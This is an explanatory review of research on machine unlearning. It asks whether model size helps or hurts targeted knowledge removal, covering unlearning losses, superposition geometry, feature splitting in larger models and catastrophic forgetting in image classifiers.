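# Whether larger neural networks make targeted knowledge removal easier

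## Knowledge removal, collateral damage and the two arguments about model size

Targeted knowledge removal is the attempt to make a trained neural network lose one body of knowledge while it keeps the rest. A language model, which is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, may have memorised private records that their subjects have a legal right to delete, copyrighted novels, or facts about pathogens that would help somebody build a weapon. Training a new network without the unwanted text would remove this knowledge, but for a large model that costs far too much. Researchers therefore try to change the existing network instead, which is called unlearning. Networks have grown from a few million parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that hold what a network has learned) to many billions. It isn't obvious whether this growth makes removal easier or harder, and there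 are decent arguments for both.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology while keeping everything else, including chemistry and medicine. These subjects overlap on Wikipedia. An article on penicillin belongs to all three, and a model that loses everything it learned from the article will do worse at chemistry. They compared their method with two cruder methods that filter the training text. A weak filter dropped only the articles that an automatic classifier had marked as biology, which left in the biology scattered through other subjects. A strict filter also dropped medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, so it removed much of what the model was supposed to keep.

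The forget set is the text whose knowledge should be removed, and the retain set is the text on which performance should stay the same. *MUSE*, an unlearning benchmark (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), gives the usual formal definitions. The retain set is the whole training set minus the forget set, and perfect unlearning produces a model that behaves exactly like one retrained on the retain set alone. Adjacent knowledge is retained knowledge that is close to the forget set, as chemistry and medicine are close to biology. In an example from *MUSE*, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is a fan wiki about them.

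Collateral damage is the loss of performance that removal causes on knowledge the model was meant to keep. It tends to be worst for knowledge closely related to what was removed. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, then tried to remove the hazardous biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on college biology held up, but its accuracy on introductory virology, which they had not meant to remove, fell sharply.

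The retain–forget trade-off is how much retained performance one must give up for a given amount of forgetting. Forgetting and retention have to be judged together because, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Negative Preference Optimization*, a model that answers every question with "I don't know" does well on forgetting but is useless. The trade-off depends on entanglement, the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share parameters or representations (the patterns of internal activity that a text produces in the network). The opposite of entanglement is separability.

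A model can also stop giving an answer that its weights still hold. This is suppression, and from the outside it looks just like removal. To show the difference, Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built models whose internal state he knew in advance. He invented 156 people and taught two small language models the birth cities of most of them. He then prepared one version that had learned the facts, one that had never seen the facts to be forgotten, and one that went through unlearning with its lower layers frozen, so that the facts had to remain. On a scale where 0.5 means that two models are indistinguishable, the suppressed and never-taught models scored between 0.51 and 0.58 when he compared their answers. Probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, separated the same models at 0.81 to 0.89.

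When Kaleem probed models treated with two standard unlearning methods, he found no more trace of the facts than in a model that had never been taught them. Yet the treated models relearned the facts faster than the never-taught one did. His networks had at most 596 million parameters and his facts were single words, so the numbers may not carry over to bigger systems. Still, the disagreement between the tests is a warning that reports that knowledge is gone often mean only that a particular test did not detect it.

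### How the unlearning methods work

Most unlearning methods solve a version of one problem, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y|x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y|x;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for the answer, and $D_f$ and $D_r$ are the forget and retain sets. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model no longer gives the answer. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is usually the ordinary training loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the model gives $y$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily damage to retained knowledge is penalized. At $\lambda = 0$ there is no penalty, and a large $\lambda$ protects that knowledge at the risk of forgetting too little. The methods differ mainly in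 the forget loss.

Gradient ascent uses the simplest one, the training loss with its sign flipped:

$$\ell_f = \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

Gradient ascent minimises the log-probability of the unwanted answer, which amounts to running training backwards. The logarithm has no lower bound, so the procedure has no natural stopping point. In a toy classifier analysed by Zhang and colleagues, an example that the model has already forgotten keeps changing the weights by a constant amount at every step. In a real language model, the result is what they call catastrophic collapse, in which general ability falls to zero and the output turns to gibberish. Adding the retain term gives a variant known as gradient difference, which reduces the damage. Fan and colleagues tested both methods with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on TOFU, a benchmark in which the model must forget made-up authors. The model's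 score for retained ability fell from 0.62 to 0.00 with gradient ascent and to 0.56 with gradient difference.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), due to Zhang and colleagues, puts a floor under the loss by comparing the model with a copy of itself from before unlearning, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Let $r$ be the probability that the model now gives to the unwanted answer, divided by the probability that the old copy gives to it. The forget loss is then

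$$\ell_f = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+r^{\beta}\big)$$

NPO is named after preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO treats the answers in the forget set as the worse ones and uses no better ones. As the probability of the answer falls, the loss levels off at zero. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$, which equals 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, so examples that the model has already forgotten have almost no effect on training. The parameter $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight shrinks, and as $\beta$ goes to zero NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their theoretical setting, the model moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly under NPO than under gradient ascent.

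SimNPO, which Fan and colleagues proposed, drops the reference copy. Their complaint is that the copy biases the effort. An example that the original model had memorised strongly has a high $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which makes its weight small, so NPO pushes least on the examples that need the most pushing. SimNPO replaces the comparison with the answer's own probability, adjusted for its length $|y|$. Let $s = -\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\,/\,|y|$, which is large when the model finds the answer unlikely. The forget loss is then

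$$\ell_f = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma(\beta s - \gamma)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ is an optional margin, normally zero. On the same TOFU task, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99, compared with 0.79 for NPO. A score of 1 means the unlearned model is statistically indistinguishable from a retrained one. Retained ability was about equal, at 0.58 for SimNPO and 0.57 for NPO.

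Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), from Li and colleagues, leaves the output probabilities alone and works on the activity inside the network. Write $h_\theta(x)$ for the activity at one chosen layer when the model reads $x$, and $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for the same activity in an untouched copy. RMU minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\,\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert^2$$

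where $u$ is a random direction, $c$ sets how far to push, and $\alpha$ plays the part of $\lambda$. When the model reads text on the forbidden subject, the later layers receive noise. When it reads anything else, they receive roughly what they always did. (The first version of the method, named CUT, took its direction from the difference between prompts describing the model as a novice and as an expert.) The procedure changes only three layers, and Li and colleagues concede that it perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

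### The argument that size helps

The case for size is a chain of three claims:

1. Larger networks store different bodies of knowledge more separately.
2. Where storage is separate, removing one body of knowledge does less collateral damage to the others.
3. The advantage lasts, so the knowledge stays gone when somebody tries to bring it back.

The intuition behind separation is that wider networks have more room to keep features apart. A small network has to pack many features into few dimensions, so their directions overlap (this is superposition). If biology and chemistry overlap less in a wide network, removing biology should do less harm to chemistry.

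Shilov and colleagues come close to asserting all of this, but for networks with separation built in. Their method reserves a few neurons and attention heads in every layer for biology. When the training text is labelled as biology, only the reserved parts change. When the text is known to be about something else, the reserved parts are switched off. After training, the method sets the reserved parts to zero. The labels always miss some biology, so Shilov and colleagues measured how much of the missed material ended up outside the reserved parts. They used a simpler setting for this, training models on English and Spanish stories with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. This leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. They infer that the method should localise knowledge better still at larger scale, while noting how small those models are. They also found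 that the removal withstood retraining much better than RMU's did, though they tested this only on the Wikipedia model, at a single size.

None of this supports the much stronger claim that an ordinary network, trained with no reserved region, stores its knowledge more tidily as it grows. Some researchers doubt that networks store knowledge tidily in the first place. Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that models are "not organized in a way that naturally lends itself" to surgical extraction after training. They are summarising earlier work, mostly on unlearning methods that failed, and those methods may have failed only because they were bad methods. Still, the burden of proof seems to me to lie with anyone who thinks that tidy storage develops without training designed to produce it.

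More direct evidence links separate storage to low damage. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) used an earlier form of the same idea to confine virology knowledge to one region of a 0.7-billion-parameter model, and then deleted the region. After a short retraining that included virology text, the model's loss was still 0.182 above its original level on virology, but only 0.032 above it on general web text. Deletion alone had raised the loss on general text by 1.939, more than the 1.687 it added on virology, so the low damage appeared only after retraining.

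Other evidence supports the outcome that the chain predicts, but not the mechanism. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that models of different sizes forget about equally well, and that larger ones keep more of their other abilities. Either separate storage or suppression would explain this result. A model that merely learns to stop answering certain questions hardly has to change anything else, so its collateral damage will be small however tangled its knowledge is. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) gives some reason to worry about suppression. It found that under gradient ascent, larger models got better at not answering questions about the target facts but still held the biographies from which those facts came. A good retain–forget trade-off therefore can't establish separate storage unless someone also checks that the knowledge has left the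 weights.

### The argument that size hurts

Larger models learn more from fewer examples. Shilov and colleagues give this as a reason to distrust data filters, since a few mislabelled documents might teach a large model what the filter was meant to exclude. The same reasoning applies after unlearning. If a larger model needs less text to learn a subject, then someone trying to restore that subject also needs less text, and mistakes in the removal do more harm.

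Larger models also infer more from what remains. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, an essay accompanying a paper co-written with Aghyad Deeb, raises the concern that a large language model could guess the removed facts unless developers remove so much that related abilities suffer. It adds that AI systems will be able to rediscover more as they become more capable, and that experiments on smaller models "won't be perfectly informative" about larger ones. Low collateral damage then becomes a liability, because a capable model could work out the missing biology from the chemistry and medicine that were preserved.

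How much this matters depends on the knowledge being removed. A model can't work out a stranger's date of birth by reasoning. The essay gives virology as an example of knowledge that is very hard to rediscover from scratch, and known classes of software vulnerability as something a model could probably rediscover with enough time to think. A general principle, such as how natural selection works, is presumably easier still. An experiment on random facts will therefore make removal look safer than it is for a subject whose facts can be inferred from one another.

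The two arguments can both be right, because one concerns the network just after the removal and the other concerns what happens when the network gets more data or more time to reason. A large model could lose its knowledge of biology with little damage to its knowledge of chemistry, then recover the biology within a week. The arguments conflict only over whether the advantage of size lasts.

A large model that had never seen any biology would also learn it quickly, so fast relearning shows that knowledge survived only if it is faster than learning in a never-taught model of the same size. One reader of the essay raised a related point, that perfectly removing Harry Potter might leave a Harry Potter-shaped hole, which a little text would fill at once. The author replied that a hole so easy to fill gives little protection anyway. That seems right if the concern is misuse, but the distinction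 still matters for understanding how networks store knowledge, because in one case the knowledge is gone and in the other it is only hidden.

### What "larger" can mean

Experimenters make networks larger in several ways, which bear differently on the arguments. Widening the layers while keeping the depth and training data fixed is the most direct test of separation, because the idea that larger networks have more room to store knowledge separately is about the number of dimensions in a layer. Experimenters can instead increase both width and depth while keeping the data fixed. The larger network then has more capacity per example and may memorise the forget set more thoroughly, which could make removal harder regardless of how separately the network stores knowledge.

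In practice, developers of large models increase the training data along with the parameters. Rathi and Radford did this with models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, training each on roughly the amount of text that makes the best use of its computing budget. This case is realistic but the hardest to interpret, because a larger unfiltered model has also been trained on more text about medicine, chemistry and everything else. Finally, researchers can use existing models, as Li and colleagues did with Zephyr-7B and the 34-billion-parameter Yi-34B. These two differ in more than size, since different developers trained them on different text.

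Differences in starting ability complicate all of these designs. Before removal, Zephyr-7B answered 65.5% of the hazardous biology questions correctly and Yi-34B answered 76.3%, where guessing gives 25%. CUT lowered these scores to 29.3% and 30.9%. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, Zephyr-7B fell from 58.5% to 57.0% and Yi-34B from 72.9% to 69.0%. The larger model lost more than twice as many points on MMLU, but it also started with a higher score on the hazardous questions. Yi-34B still lost about twice as many MMLU points for each point it lost on the hazardous questions.

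Two unrelated models, each run at a single setting, are weak evidence, but the example shows how much the conclusion can depend on the metric.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* reports that larger models memorise more of the target text before unlearning starts, and that the gap is widest for word-for-word reproduction. If Fan and colleagues are right that NPO pushes least on strongly memorised examples, then the same NPO settings produce weaker unlearning in a larger model, so using identical settings across sizes is not a fair comparison. Retuning for each model has its own problems. Kaleem could not get RMU to work on GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) in any of three configurations, because the model's general language ability broke down before it forgot anything. On Qwen3-0.6B, which is almost five times larger, RMU succeeded once he ran it for 1,500 steps instead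 of 600. This is not clear evidence that size helps, because the two models also differ in architecture, age and training data.

One remedy is to compare models only at a matched operating point, as Kaleem does. This is the earliest moment when accuracy on the forget set is at most 15%, accuracy on the retain set is at least 80% of its original value, and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, has risen by no more than 20%. Matching models this way makes the forgetting comparable, but the limits on damage are still relative to each model's starting point.

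Rathi and Radford measure the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, meaning how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's loss on medical articles. A slowdown of 100 means the same thing for a small model as for a large one, unlike a ten-point difference in exam scores. However, prediction loss is only an indirect measure of the ability to answer medical questions. Rathi and Radford tested their smaller models on exam questions too, but even the unfiltered ones were too weak to give any signal, so their exam results come only from the models with 1.8 billion parameters.

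## Whether wider networks keep features further apart

The claim that larger networks store knowledge more separately depends on how networks store information. On the most common account, a network represents its input as a collection of features, which are properties such as "this text is in French" or "this word names a drug". A layer of width $d$ produces $d$ numbers for each piece of text, so its activity is a point in a $d$-dimensional space. Each feature has its own direction in that space, and the activity is the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Later layers can read a feature by measuring how far the activity extends along its direction.

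These readings don't disturb one another if the directions are all at right angles. But a $d$-dimensional space has only $d$ such directions, and a language model can use far more features than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how small networks get past this limit. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them, with a final ReLU step that turns negative outputs into zero. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon.

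This superposition causes interference. If two directions overlap, the presence of one feature looks like a faint presence of the other. The interference is tolerable when features are sparse, because two rare features seldom occur together and the ReLU filters out small errors. High-dimensional spaces also help because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. They add that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from models this small.

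Interference matters for unlearning because anyone who deletes a feature's direction also deletes a piece of every feature that overlaps with it.

### The overlap calculation

If feature directions are random vectors of length 1 with $d$ coordinates, the typical (root-mean-square) overlap between two of them is $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.031 at a width of 1,024 and 0.016 at a width of 4,096. This follows from choosing the axes so that one feature lies along the first axis. Its overlap with any other feature is then that feature's first coordinate. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average, so each averages $1/d$, and the square root of that is the typical overlap.

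A body of knowledge takes up more than one direction. Suppose the forget set occupies a $k$-dimensional subspace of the network's $d$-dimensional activation space, and removal deletes everything in that subspace. A random feature outside the forget set has on average a fraction $k/d$ of its squared length there, so its reading along its own direction falls by the same fraction.

| Width $d$ | Typical overlap of two features | Dimensions removed $k$ | Average loss to every other feature |
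|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 32 | 3.1% |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 32 | 0.8% |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 128 | 3.1% |

Most individual features lose an amount fairly close to the average. At a width of 1,024 with 32 dimensions removed, about 95% of random features lose between 1.6% and 4.7%.

In the last row, the knowledge to be removed takes up dimensions in proportion to width, so a network four times wider suffers the same damage. More generally, if $k$ grows as $d^a$, the damage changes as $d^{a-1}$, so greater width reduces the damage only when $a$ is below 1. A larger model usually knows more biology than a smaller one, so $k$ may grow with width.

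Unlearning methods such as NPO and RMU adjust weights by training and needn't delete a whole subspace, so they could do better than $k/d$. They could also do worse, since training may disturb directions unrelated to the forget set.

### Why related knowledge is different

Assuming that features point in random directions underestimates the overlap between related subjects. If a chemistry feature has an overlap of 0.5 with one of the deleted biology directions, the deletion removes at least 25% of the feature's squared length, whether the layer has 1,024 dimensions or 4,096. Widening the layer helps here only if training also moves the chemistry feature away from the biology directions.

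Training can favor placing correlated features close together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, took the 10,000 most frequent words in a large body of text, leaving out words like "the", and recorded which appeared in each passage. They trained a network with one narrow layer to compress and reconstruct these records. Words in real text are correlated, so a passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas". The network placed correlated words close together because the overlap between them helps the reconstruction instead of adding noise.

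The words formed distinct clusters by meaning with 200 dimensions and weaker clusters with 800, which is some support for the idea that width separates related knowledge. But the clusters came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. Weight decay favors shared directions because they keep the squared weights smaller. If each of $n$ features has its own vector of length 1, the squared weights add up to about $n$, whereas a network that exploits the correlations needs a total of only about $d$. Developers often train language models with weight decay, so related features may well stay close in wide models too. The evidence for the clusters comes partly from two-dimensional maps of the word vectors, which show groups well but distances between them poorly.

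### Interference in wider networks

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore studied how interference changes with width in a version of the 2022 toy model. They used up to 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others, and layers with far fewer dimensions. They controlled the amount of superposition by adjusting weight decay, which they could also reverse to push every feature's vector towards length 1.

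Under weak superposition, the network represents only the most frequent features (in the extreme case, about as many as it has dimensions) and leaves out the rest. Its loss is roughly the total frequency of the features it leaves out, so how fast the loss falls with width depends on how quickly feature frequencies drop off. Under strong superposition, every feature gets a vector, and the loss comes from overlaps between the vectors. In this case, the loss fell as $1/d$, where $d$ is the width, for a wide range of frequency patterns.

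The reason is geometric. If $\nu$ vectors of length 1 share a $d$-dimensional space, with $\nu$ at least $d$, the largest overlap between any two of them cannot be smaller than

$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{\nu-d}{d(\nu-1)}}$$

which is close to $1/\sqrt{d}$ when there are many more vectors than dimensions. The average squared overlap has the floor $\kappa^2$, or about $1/d$, and random vectors already sit almost on it. So training can do very little to lower the average overlap. What it can change is which pairs of features bear the overlap, and for unlearning that is the more important question.

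In the toy model, Liu and colleagues found that roughly the $d^2/2$ most frequent features could have overlaps close to the lower bound, and that rarer features overlapped more.

They then looked at four families of open-weight language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and took its vector from the output head, the final matrix that turns activity into predictions. The mean squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly as $1/d$, where $d$ is the network's width. They also fitted the models' prediction loss as a constant plus a term that shrinks with width. This term fell as $1/d^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$, compared with the exponent of 1 that the toy model predicts.

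In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report the same 0.91 ± 0.04 and caution that the measurements support one interpretation of the output head but do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. The exponent also describes how well models predict text, not how well a subject could be removed from them. Liu and colleagues note that the layers that process the representations also contribute to the loss, and that they had to assume this contribution scales similarly.

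The head is also limited as evidence here because developers fix the vocabulary before training, so the number of tokens doesn't grow the way a model's stock of facts does. It therefore tests something like the second row of the table above, where width grows and the stored material stays the same. An average over all pairs of tokens also gives almost no information about the few pairs that are closely related.

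Some of the same researchers found that widening a network doesn't always reduce interference. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy model on 10,000 equally frequent features, with 50 present at a time on average. Narrow networks gave some features proper vectors and others almost none, even though all the features were equally useful. As the network widened, it first represented more features. The loss settled into its $1/d$ decline only after every feature had a vector.

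Their approximation for the noise on a represented feature shows what this does to interference. If the network represents $r$ features, of which $E_r$ are present in a given input, the variance of the noise is proportional to

$$E_r\cdot\frac{r-d}{d(r-1)}$$

When features are equally frequent, $E_r$ is proportional to $r$, and the whole expression is roughly proportional to $r/d - 1$. Guo and colleagues found that $r/d$, the number of represented features per dimension, peaks near the width at which the network begins to represent the last features. Up to that width, a wider network has more noise on each feature it stores, even though any two features overlap less. This width grows in proportion to the number of features present at once, up to a logarithmic factor, and is larger when some features are rarer than others. The vectors in the output heads suggest that language models are past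 this width for tokens. It is much less clear whether they are past it for obscure facts, since there may always be more of them to learn.

### Width is not the same as size

All of these results are about width, but people usually describe a model's size by its number of parameters. Katta (2024) argues in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* that two models with the same number of parameters can have different numbers of features per neuron. The number of parameters in a language model is roughly the width squared times the number of layers, so a model with twice the width and a quarter of the layers has about as many parameters as the original. Earlier scaling research found that a model's performance depends only weakly on its shape, so the two should predict text about equally well. If they do so by learning the same features, the wider model has to fit them into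 half as many neurons in total, so it has twice as many features per neuron.

Packing features more tightly works only if the features are sparser. But how often a feature occurs depends on the training text, which is the same for both models. Katta concludes that if models that perform equally well also learn identical features, superposition within layers cannot fully explain how networks represent features. He doesn't claim to know which assumption is wrong.

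The argument is theoretical and assumes that features are divided evenly among layers, which may not hold in real models. If it is even roughly right, features are more crowded in a wider model with the same number of parameters.

In practice width grows slowly. Liu and colleagues estimate that in the Chinchilla family of language models, the number of parameters grows as the width to the power 2.52. A tenfold larger model is then only about 2.5 times wider, and the mean squared overlap of random features falls by the same factor. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained language models in 152 shapes, with between 0.3 million and 50 million parameters, to find the best way to divide a fixed parameter budget between depth and width. The best depth grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.46. Width therefore grew as roughly the power 0.27, which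 would make a tenfold larger model less than twice as wide. Their models were tiny by current standards and the exponent depends on their training recipe, but Liu and colleagues observe something similar in much larger models, which seem to have grown mainly in depth between 70 and 700 billion parameters. Any benefit from extra room should therefore shrink as models get larger.

### Whether features sharpen, split or stay the same

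The calculations above treat the features as fixed. Larger networks may also represent the same features differently, for example by giving a feature its own neuron where a smaller network spreads it across many neurons.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, using seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained classifiers to detect more than 100 features from a layer's neurons, limiting each classifier to between one and 256 neurons. If a classifier using one neuron does nearly as well as one using 256, the feature is concentrated in that neuron.

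On average, features were more concentrated in larger models, but this was mostly true of certain kinds, such as programming languages and facts about people. Parts of speech and compound words hardly changed with size, and some very simple features of the text were more concentrated in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models learn a larger number of rare features and can dedicate neurons to some of them, and that they also split broad features into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting in online posts.

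Splitting makes removal harder if it spreads a subject over more directions, because that raises $k$. An experiment in the same paper might illustrate this effect. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond almost only to French text and switched them off one at a time. Switching off one such neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Text in other languages was nearly unaffected.

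Because French was the target of the deletion, the smaller increase means that the larger model lost about 40 times less of the targeted knowledge, not that it suffered less collateral damage. The larger model also had about 44 times as many neurons (524,000 against 12,000), so the result is consistent with knowledge of French spreading out as the network grows. However, the comparison covers only one feature and deletes one neuron at a time, and a larger model might have other neurons that do the same job.

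Researchers have since turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary's entries, called latents, are estimates of the model's features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained them on a series of increasingly large models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With the number of active latents held at 32, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. This suggests that larger models have more features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) draws on this result to argue that superposition doesn't go away with scale, since the number of useful concepts grows along with the capacity to store them. The paper does not establish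 how the arrangement of features changes with scale.

Counting latents is an unreliable way to count features, however. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same kind of representation. Some latents in the larger dictionaries closely matched ones in the smaller dictionaries, others were finer versions of them, and some had no counterpart. The count can rise when only the autoencoder gets bigger. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) lists this among the limits of its own method, because it is unclear whether a wider autoencoder discovers features or creates them. Gao and colleagues partly avoid the problem by holding the reconstruction error constant, but even their largest dictionary, with 16 million latents, missed a great deal. When they substituted its reconstruction for GPT-4's activity, the model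 predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

### How far apart individual facts are

The most direct evidence on stored knowledge comes from model editing, which changes single facts in a trained network. *Knowledge in Superposition* asks how much an edit to one fact disturbs another. Let $a_i$ be the activity inside a layer when the model processes the subject of fact $i$, and let $C$ be the covariance matrix of such activity. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) shows that the disturbance to fact $j$ is proportional to

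$$p_{ij} = \frac{a_i^{T} C^{-1} a_j}{a_i^{T} C^{-1} a_i}$$

The matrix $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions that are active for nearly every fact. The edit does not affect fact $j$ if $p_{ij}$ is 0, and it changes facts $i$ and $j$ equally if $p_{ij}$ is 1.

The paper computes this for every pair among 128 facts, in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families. Within each family, the values tended to cluster more tightly around zero as the models grew, which suggests that larger models store most facts further apart. Kurtosis, the statistic used to track the trend, rises when a few values are extreme compared with the rest, and it doesn't change if every overlap shrinks by the same factor. Rising kurtosis is therefore compatible with most pairs separating while a few still overlap strongly.

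A few pairs did stay close together. The poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, both native speakers of Russian, had a value above 0.95 in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, and 1.00 in the larger GPT-J. Changing Mayakovsky's native language at that layer would also change Bukovsky's. Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 also had a value of 1.00 in GPT-J. The paper attributes such pairs to related meaning, but spelling may explain some of the overlap. Both surnames end in "ovsky" and both product names end in ".1", and the first layer of a language model has little information beyond the current word piece. Later layers, which deal more with meaning, showed more superposition than early ones.

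A typical pair of unrelated features is probably further apart in a wider network, and the evidence is reasonably consistent across toy models, output heads and stored facts. That doesn't necessarily make a whole subject easier to remove, because the number of features grows too. Suppose, for illustration, that a network fills the $d^2/2$ places that Liu and colleagues found for well-separated features, and that 0.1% of those features are about biology. There would be about 525 biology features at a width of 1,024 and about 8,400 at 4,096. If their directions were random, they would span half of the narrower layer and all of the wider one, so deleting the subspace they span in the wider network would delete everything in that layer.

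It is not unreasonable to assume that the number of features grows with the square of width. Shi and colleagues describe a theoretical result that, for certain families of logical tasks, the number of new features a network of fixed depth and precision can compute grows with width $d$ at most roughly as $d^2/\log d$.

Real biology features are correlated, so they should occupy many fewer dimensions than this. The clustering that Prieto and colleagues found keeps $k$ small and protects unrelated knowledge such as French grammar. But it also puts chemistry and medicine close to biology, where removal does the most harm. Removing biology from a larger model could therefore do less damage to knowledge in general but just as much to adjacent knowledge.

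Settling the question would require taking models that differ only in width, counting the dimensions a subject occupies in each, and measuring how much of a neighbouring subject lies in those dimensions. None of these studies does this. Research on fine-tuning comes closer, because it measures how nearly orthogonal a model's representations of whole tasks are.

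## Whether larger pretrained models forget less during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually on a much smaller set of new data. It often damages unrelated abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Unlike unlearning, this forgetting is unintended, but it is indirect evidence about unlearning because it shows how much updating one part of a network's knowledge disturbs the rest. If larger networks store different knowledge more separately, they should also forget less when they learn something new.

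### The original result in image classifiers

The best-known evidence that larger pretrained models forget less during fine-tuning comes from *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022). The paper mainly tested image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which contains about 14 million labelled images in roughly 26,000 categories. Its three vision transformers, which read an image as a sequence of patches, had 5.7, 19.6 and 86.7 million parameters, with both width and depth increasing with size. Its five ResNets, an older convolutional design, had between 14.0 and 62.6 million parameters, with only depth increasing.

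In the main experiment, each network learned to tell apart airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, and then dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Ramasesh and colleagues tried several learning rates for the second task and tracked accuracy on both tasks, so they could compare models at the best trade-off each could reach between the two. While learning the second task, the smallest transformer lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first, and the largest lost less than 0.5%. In an earlier study of the same kind of sequence, a small ResNet lost close to 40%, and still lost 5% when it kept practising on stored examples of the first task.

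The pattern held in longer sequences and on other images. The largest transformer learned ten tasks in a row and lost 1.8% per task on average. On six further datasets, including flowers, cars and house numbers, error fell with model size roughly as a power law. The exponents ranged from −0.31 to −1.53, which means that doubling the number of parameters removes between about a fifth and about two thirds of the error. The smaller ResNets followed this trend less closely.

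Larger models also start out better at the tasks, which alone might make them look more robust. To check, Ramasesh and colleagues stopped fine-tuning their pretrained ResNets on the first task early, so that their accuracy was no better than that of ResNets trained from scratch. The pretrained networks still forgot less, and their advantage grew with size. Among the networks trained from scratch, size brought no clear benefit. This difference is hard to explain by capacity alone, since a ResNet with 62.6 million parameters has the same capacity whether or not it has been pretrained.

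### How separately the networks represent the classes

Ramasesh and colleagues then measured how much the representations of different classes overlapped. Let $f_A$ be a table with one row for each image of class $A$, holding the activity in the network's second-to-last layer, and let $\Theta_{AB} = f_A f_B^{T}$, which contains the dot product of every image in $A$ with every image in $B$. The trace overlap is

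$$S_{AB} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta_{AB}\Theta_{AB}^{T})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta_{AA}\Theta_{AA}^{T})\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta_{BB}\Theta_{BB}^{T})}}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squares of those dot products, and the denominator rescales it. The overlap is 0 if every image in one class is at right angles to every image in the other, and 1 if the two classes use the same directions in the same proportions.

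The overlap was computed after the first task and before the second, then averaged over pairs of classes from different tasks. For a ResNet with 42.5 million parameters, the average was 0.907 when trained from scratch and 0.466 when pretrained. Among pretrained models, the overlap fell as size grew. Among ResNets trained from scratch, it showed no clear trend, which matches the results on forgetting.

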